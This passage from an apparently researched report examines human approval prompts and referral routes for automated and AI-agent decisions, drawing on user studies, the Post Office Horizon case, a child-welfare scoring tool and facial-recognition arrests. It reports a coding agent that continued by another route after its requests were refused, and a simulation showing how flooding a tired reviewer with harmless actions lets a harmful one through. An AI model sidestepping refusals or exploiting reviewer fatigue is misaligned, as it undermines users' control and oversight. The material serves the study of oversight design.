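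One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the user. A third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Every action | AI review first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
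| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when the prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of excess actions than people who approved each action, a difference of about 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32). The assistant completed nearly all the necessary actions in every group. The rules didn't reliably save time.

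The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then usually approved the action when prompted. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the prompt. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only excess actions. They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, so keeping the choice open was reasonable.

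It is less clear why these people approved more at the prompt than the others. They saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", so people with strict "never" rules answered fewer prompts. But that can't explain their lower overall blocking rate, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Writing rules may have made people feel protected already. Yan did not test this, and participants in all three groups reported a similar sense of control.

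The design has some weaknesses. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar without them. Calling every excess action an error is also debatable. In the group that approved each action, 88% agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have wanted the call.

In Yan's study, people asked to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the excess ones, while testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the number and wording of the requests are plausible reasons for the gap. Seven of Yan's 18 prompts contained something that should have been stopped, and each described its action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

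Filtering out harmless requests didn't raise the catch rate in Yan's experiment. When an AI reviewed the actions first, seven of every ten prompts were excess actions, but people blocked slightly fewer excess actions than when they saw all 18 actions. An 18-action day is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the filter may have had little fatigue to reduce. A filter might help more over weeks of work, as long as the remaining cases don't exceed what people can review. The same limit applies to specialists who receive referrals.

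### What a yes or no tells the system

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. These self-reports probably overstate how carefully people read, since they don't always notice when they have stopped.

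Most respondents said they paid more attention to riskier requests. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible if the prompt makes the risk visible, but it doesn't help if a dangerous request looks routine.

Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people also click "allow" when they are tired or in a hurry. A system that learns from those clicks could give itself permissions the user never considered. Datadog's stored feedback on diagnoses carries a similar risk.

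A refusal can be as unclear as an approval. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. He couldn't tell whether the new method respected his refusals. He might have objected to one command or to the whole approach, and a "deny" button records both the same way. Salerno and colleagues recommend a separate answer for each.

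Some developers' tools already let reviewers do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes software from LangChain that lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each action, and a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that returns control so that a person can change the details first. A reviewer who likes the action but wants a different folder can edit it instead of rejecting it, so a rejection is more likely to mean that something is wrong.

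A tool also needs to distinguish between rejecting one diagnosis and rejecting every diagnosis that shares its suspected cause. If an engineer rejects "the 14:02 release caused the outage" because the failures began at 13:58, that reason rules out any mechanism by which the release could have started them. A tool that records only "Rejected" could suggest the same release again with a different mechanism.

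## Sending cases to specialists

A reviewer who doubts a diagnosis often can't settle the question alone. The doubt is useful only if the case reaches someone who can, which depends partly on the approval prompt.

### Ways out of the prompt

Prompt A gives the engineer no way to send a case to an expert. If the engineer presses "Reject", the tool might discard its diagnosis, run again or do nothing, and none of these brings in the database team. With Prompt B, a case can reach an expert through "Yes", and also through "Cannot tell" as long as somebody is responsible for those cases. If "Cannot tell" only returns a case to its original queue, reviewers will soon learn to avoid that answer.

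"Cannot tell" can also mean different things. An engineer who can't see the database's logs needs more evidence, while one who can see them but can't interpret them needs a specialist. A short follow-up question about what is missing would show which one the engineer needs.

Approving usually takes one click, while referring a case can mean finding out who is on call, writing a summary and waking that person up. That effort would probably lead people to approve more wrong diagnoses, as the extra work for rejections did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Software can do much of this work by choosing the contact and attaching the evidence. But if referring a case becomes easier than examining it, reviewers may refer cases just to avoid deciding.

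The content of the referral matters too. A database specialist can start with the evidence if the referral includes the alert times, the failing requests and a list of the checks already made. Sending only "The 14:02 release caused the outage, please confirm" repeats the problem with Prompt A.

### No way to dispute a shortfall on screen

The UK Post Office's Horizon system shows how much harm can result when cases have no route to a specialist. Horizon is accounting software, not AI, that the Post Office introduced in its branches in about 2000. Sub-postmasters, who ran most of these branches as self-employed agents, had to use it. When Horizon reported a shortfall, it gave the amount but not the cause. The Post Office's position was that the sub-postmaster must have caused the shortfall through a mistake or dishonesty, and it demanded payment.

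Sub-postmasters had to complete a Branch Trading Statement every four or five weeks. In a case brought by about 550 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that sub-postmasters could not use Horizon itself to dispute a shortfall. They could only telephone a helpline, and the statement did not show whether they had called. A statement containing £3,000 of disputed items therefore looked the same as one the sub-postmaster fully agreed with.

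One option on the screen was "settle centrally", which could easily suggest that head office would resolve the problem. According to *Accepting or disputing losses or gains in branch*, an undated Post Office guidance note by Winn, choosing it meant "you accept the loss or gain" unless the sub-postmaster also followed a separate dispute process. The Post Office told the court that it took disputed amounts out of the branch account. Fraser found that it did not, and that it still treated them as debts.

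The helpline was a poor substitute for a button to dispute a shortfall. Louise Dar, one of the claimants, called two or three times a month, and staff mostly told her to recount and pay whatever was still missing. Another claimant, Mrs Stubbs, had called many times about one shortfall, thinking she was disputing it, before someone asked whether she wanted to report "a dispute".

Sub-postmasters also lacked the evidence to settle the question themselves. Under the old paper system, they could investigate a discrepancy. Alan Bates, who had experience in IT, tried to trace his first unexplained Horizon shortfall in 2000 and realised that branches couldn't get the information they needed to do so. A dispute button would have recorded that he hadn't accepted the debt, though it would not have given him that information.

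Fraser did not decide in this judgment whether Horizon worked properly. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) later concluded that the original version could show losses that were "illusory rather than real", and that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew this before the system went into use. By the time the report was published, some sub-postmasters had gone bankrupt or to prison.

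The Post Office renamed the button in May 2021. Okafor (2021), in the internal presentation *Replacing the term 'Settle Centrally'*, gives the new name as "Review or Dispute". Officially, the button's meaning also changed, and the money would now move to a holding account to await payment, correction, dispute or investigation. But the presentation also contains the note "No change to process", and sub-postmasters still had to phone to explain what they wanted, although staff would contact anyone who forgot. Post Office's *The Review or Dispute option on Horizon* (2023) announced that the words "CALL BSC", for Branch Support Centre, would also appear on the button.

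YouGov surveyed sub-postmasters for the inquiry in *Horizon Inquiry* (2024). Of the 665 who had seen unexplained discrepancies since January 2020, 74% said they generally resolved them themselves or with the branch's money, 34% used "Review or Dispute" and 19% used the support centre (respondents could give several answers). Half of those with discrepancies said the typical amount was under £200, so paying may often have been less trouble than disputing. The period includes 16 months before the new name was introduced, and only 16% of the sub-postmasters invited took part. With those reservations, the figures suggest that a better label achieves little when disputing a discrepancy still takes more effort than paying it.

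### The wrong team, or the right team with the wrong idea

Approving a cause can keep a case from reaching the right specialists, even where a route to them exists. If the engineer approves "the 14:02 release" as the cause, the incident will probably go to the developers who wrote that release. They will search their changes for a fault while the database problem continues. If they then pass the case on with the same explanation attached, the database team may look only at queries that ran after 14:02 and miss the trouble that began by 13:58.

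Misrouting is common in large cloud services. *DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly a third of customer-reported incidents at Microsoft's cloud service moved between teams at least once. It also cites research in which reassigned incidents took more than ten times as long to contain. Part of that difference is probably because difficult incidents are both slower to contain and harder to route. *DeepTriage* does not measure how often a mistaken diagnosis sent an incident to the wrong team.

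The researchers built software that recommends a team without first naming a cause. It uses details such as the affected device, along with the incident's title, summary and first three discussion entries. They found that these early entries held the important information for routing, while later ones mostly concerned the root cause and attempted fixes. This is some of the best evidence that choosing a team takes less information than finding the cause. However, a wrong diagnosis in the title or summary could mislead such software as well as people.

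*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) gives another reason to be careful with titles. Automatic monitors sent 90.7% of the incidents they detected to the right team first time, partly because the titles they generate include the name of the affected service. For incidents that people detected, the figure was 85.7%. The gap is small, and the incidents people detected may have been harder to place. Still, "Checkout failing since 13:58" is a more useful title for routing than "Outage caused by 14:02 release", because it describes what was observed rather than a guess about the cause.

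Medical research offers more evidence on how a proposed cause affects the expert who receives it. The main analysis in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022) covered 39 medical interns, who were each given six fictional referral letters. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a wrong one and two described only the complaint.

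| Diagnosis in the letter | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Average number of diagnoses considered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| Correct | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| Wrong | 0.51 | 1.42 |

Interns considered fewer possibilities when the letter suggested a diagnosis, but a wrong suggestion did not detectably reduce their accuracy. The experiment was too small to rule out some harm. The interns also listed the possibilities only after diagnosing all six patients, so they may have included some they hadn't thought of at first. Staal and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong clinical information misled doctors, including experienced ones. They propose that novices may resist a suggestion better because they reason more deliberately.

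Other evidence makes inherited anchoring plausible in practice. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025) describes a study of patients who went from an emergency department to an ordinary ward and then needed intensive care within 48 hours. Anchoring was the most prominent bias in cases where the diagnosis had changed, though knowing how a case ended may influence that judgment. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022) reports three experiments in which physicians who were very certain at the start asked for less information and changed their diagnosis less often. A referral that presents a guess confidently could create that certainty.

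A triage label can also anchor people. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) lists triage labels and another clinician's first impression among the early information that can unduly influence a diagnosis. A team that receives a case labelled "Database team needed" may likewise find some database irregularity and stop looking, even if the payment provider is at fault.

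Some forensic laboratories try to avoid this problem with blind verification, in which a second examiner compares fingerprints without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. An incident system could similarly show the specialist the evidence and record a first opinion before revealing the tool's diagnosis. The benefit might be modest, since the radiologists in Milan often switched to the AI's wrong answer even after recording their own. But independence has some value in itself. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020) describes research in which people matched faces better in pairs than alone, but not as well as two people with independent errors should.

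### Child-welfare calls with the wrong score

The most informative field study of a triage decision concerns a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect, without having to establish what happened to the child. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20, based largely on the likelihood that authorities will later remove the child from home. Calls with the highest removal scores also carry the label "mandatory screen-in", but staff can still decline to investigate them if a supervisor approves.

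A software fault, which often returned zeros in place of information about a family's history, then made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and decided. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff overrode the mandatory label, choosing not to investigate, for 34% of all calls that had it and 43% of those that should not have had it, even though each override took extra effort. This shows some ability to recognise exaggerated scores, but not much, as staff still investigated the other 57% of wrongly labelled calls.

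Staff coped much better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others. Staff investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label about equally often, whatever score appeared.

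Bernstein's radiologists, by contrast, often followed a false "Normal". The hotline staff probably did better partly because, besides seeing the score, they had heard the call and could open the family's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so staff hired later might not do as well.

The tool did not explain its scores either. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that an explanation might have exposed the false zeros, or might have satisfied staff so that they didn't open the records. An automated outage report carries the same risk, because the engineer may read its finished account instead of the logs.

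The study does not show that a triage question makes people more critical than a request for endorsement, because everyone answered the same question and the errors were not randomly assigned. The recalculated score is only an estimate of risk, so staff who disagreed with it were not necessarily wrong. They also may not have noticed that a score was faulty. If they relied mainly on the call and the records, their decisions would follow the true risk anyway. This is encouraging for designers, because it means good evidence can protect a decision even when nobody detects the error.

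### When software leaves a case unresolved

A tool can also leave the question open. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, studied this with a task modelled on automatic passport gates. Students decided whether each of 210 pairs of photographs showed the same person. A label on the screen read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the main version of the task, 60% of labels were correct, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved".

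Students did worse when the labels were wrong, even after being told to ignore them. In a second experiment, 30 students were told that some labels were wrong and that they should check each pair carefully. The table gives their results, treating a pair of different people as an impostor to catch. The d′ and c values are rough calculations from the published averages.

| Label on screen | Impostors caught | Genuine pairs rejected | d′ | c |
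|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" | 48% | 15% | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| "Unresolved" | 69% | 26% | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| "Different" | 70% | 34% | 0.94 | −0.06 |

Students caught many more impostors when the label was "unresolved" instead of "same", but they also rejected more genuine pairs. This was mostly because the "same" label had made them reluctant to reject a pair. Their ability to tell genuine pairs from impostors changed little. The estimates for impostors are imprecise because each student saw only three with a wrong label and three marked "unresolved".

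A third experiment made the labels seem more reliable by removing the wrong ones from the first two-thirds of the task and giving feedback at the start. When wrong labels appeared in the last third, accuracy on impostors was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. A long run of correct diagnoses could have the same effect on an engineer.

In all three experiments, only the machine could answer "unresolved", while the students had to choose between "same" and "different". The results therefore support letting a tool withhold a weak diagnosis, but they don't show how people use a "cannot tell" button. An experiment on that button would need a specialist to receive the cases, and it would need to count how many errors the button prevents and how often people choose it for cases they could have settled.

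### Why referring everything fails

The low referral threshold calculated earlier assumes that the specialist has time to look at the cases referred. If the specialist doesn't, referring every case may not be the safest choice, even if a missed referral is much worse than an unnecessary one.

Suppose a tool produces 40 diagnoses a day, of which eight need a database specialist. The specialist has six hours for referrals and spends 30 minutes on each, so they can review 12. The 12 cases the engineers find most doubtful include six of the eight that need a specialist. The specialist takes cases in the order they arrive. The table shows the average results for the first day.

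| Cases referred | Cases among them that need the specialist | Of those, seen the same day | Cases left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 7 | 4.2 | 8 |
| 40 | 8 | 2.4 | 28 |

Referring every case ensures that none is permanently overlooked, but on the first day the specialist sees fewer than half as many important cases as with 12 referrals. After five days, 140 cases are waiting, which is almost 12 days' work. Seeing all 40 each day would leave the specialist only nine minutes for each. Once the queue is full, a new referral is worthwhile only if it is more urgent than the case it delays, so the threshold for referral has to rise. A team should plan for fewer than 12 referrals on an average day, because some days will bring more.

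The hotline in Allegheny County had a similar limit. Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because the agency could not handle more, but they chose different calls. The share of investigations in which social workers provided new services or found a case already open rose from 37% to 44%. When capacity is fixed, this share is a better measure of routing than the number of referrals.

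Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a limit on attention instead of time. In the model, software gives each action proposed by an AI agent a risk score. Actions below a chosen score go ahead, and the rest go to a person. That person is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then tires. The chance of catching a dangerous action at review number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

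With C at 25, a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. A reviewer who is sent too many actions tires and misses dangerous ones, but if too few are sent, dangerous actions go through without review. Turan applied the formula to 125 actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest referral rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed if all are referred |
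|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest rate is below 100% in each case, but this follows from the assumptions. No real person took part. Turan chose how fast the reviewer tires, allowed no recovery from breaks and assumed perfect judgement at the start. One person decided which actions were dangerous, and two-thirds were. The 64% and 72% are therefore not targets for an organisation to copy. Evidence that real people become less careful, including the falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers, supports the general idea but not this formula.

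The result also depends on the order of review. In the formula, each review makes only later reviews less accurate. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding safer-looking ones at the end would not affect the earlier decisions, and even a tired reviewer would catch a fifth of any dangerous ones among them. Referring everything would then be the safest policy in the model. Real cases arrive throughout the day, so software can reorder only those already waiting, as medical triage software does with urgent scans. Where that is possible, reviewing the riskiest cases first may work better than referring fewer cases.

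An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that refers 88% of routine actions lets the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that refers 26% still stops it after 50 but begins to fail after about 100, so referring fewer actions delays the problem without removing it.

### Leads that became identifications

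Face recognition in US policing shows the danger of relying on narrow wording. Software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns possible matches. Official policies describe these matches as leads for police to investigate further. According to the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, Detroit's 2019 policy states in capital letters that a result is "not to be considered a positive identification". The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a result "a strong clue, and nothing more". On paper, a match is a triage judgement that leaves the suspect's identity undecided.

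Robert Dillon's case suggests how that judgement can widen. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 for allegedly trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, some 300 miles from his home. Facial recognition software had returned a "93 percent match" with a surveillance image, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Dillon later sued. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives his side rather than a court's findings, alleges that the software had only included him in a list of possible matches, that the investigating officer treated this as a near-certain identification, and that the officer skipped routine checks that would have ruled him out.

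A figure such as 93% makes this mistake easier to make. Face recognition scores usually measure how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. Suppose a database holds a million photographs, and one stranger in 100,000 looks similar enough to get a high score. A search would then return about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit was in the database. If the culprit was there too, each of the 11 would have about a 9% chance of being the right person before police looked at any other evidence.

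The later checks may not have been independent either. The complaint alleges that the officer's application for an arrest warrant omitted important evidence in Dillon's favour. If so, the judge who approved the warrant, like a specialist who receives only the proposed cause, could assess whether the account was convincing but not whether the missing facts contradicted it.

Showing the match to a witness can create a similar problem. The software selects someone because they resemble the person in the image, and a witness may pick them out of a photo line-up for the same reason. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups tainted in this way. In other cases, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the two faces after seeing the software's suggestion. Both checks mostly repeat the original comparison, even though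 they look like extra evidence.

Misidentifications can have severe consequences. The AI Incident Database lists Christopher Gatlin, who spent more than 16 months in jail in Missouri after a reported misidentification. British police chiefs advise officers to treat facial recognition matches as intelligence, not fact, yet police arrested a man over a burglary 100 miles away after a false match, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. The man, who has a beard, said the suspect looked about ten years younger and had no facial hair.

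These cases show that officers can treat a result as an answer even when it is called a lead, but not how often they do, because correct arrests and properly discarded matches attract less attention. Police still see a face and a name, just as Bernstein's radiologists saw "Abnormal" beside a question about follow-up. The same problem could arise if an engineer answers "Yes" to Prompt B and the incident file then records "database fault".

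A stronger safeguard would limit what a lead can trigger. A police system could prepare a warrant application only after an officer had entered evidence that did not depend on the suspect's appearance, such as phone location or payment records. An incident system could keep the cause marked as unknown until a specialist had recorded a test that could have disproved the suspected cause. Detroit tightened its rules after three wrongful arrests and a 2024 settlement, and its face recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Fewer searches should mean fewer false matches, but the drop doesn't show whether officers now handle each match more carefully.
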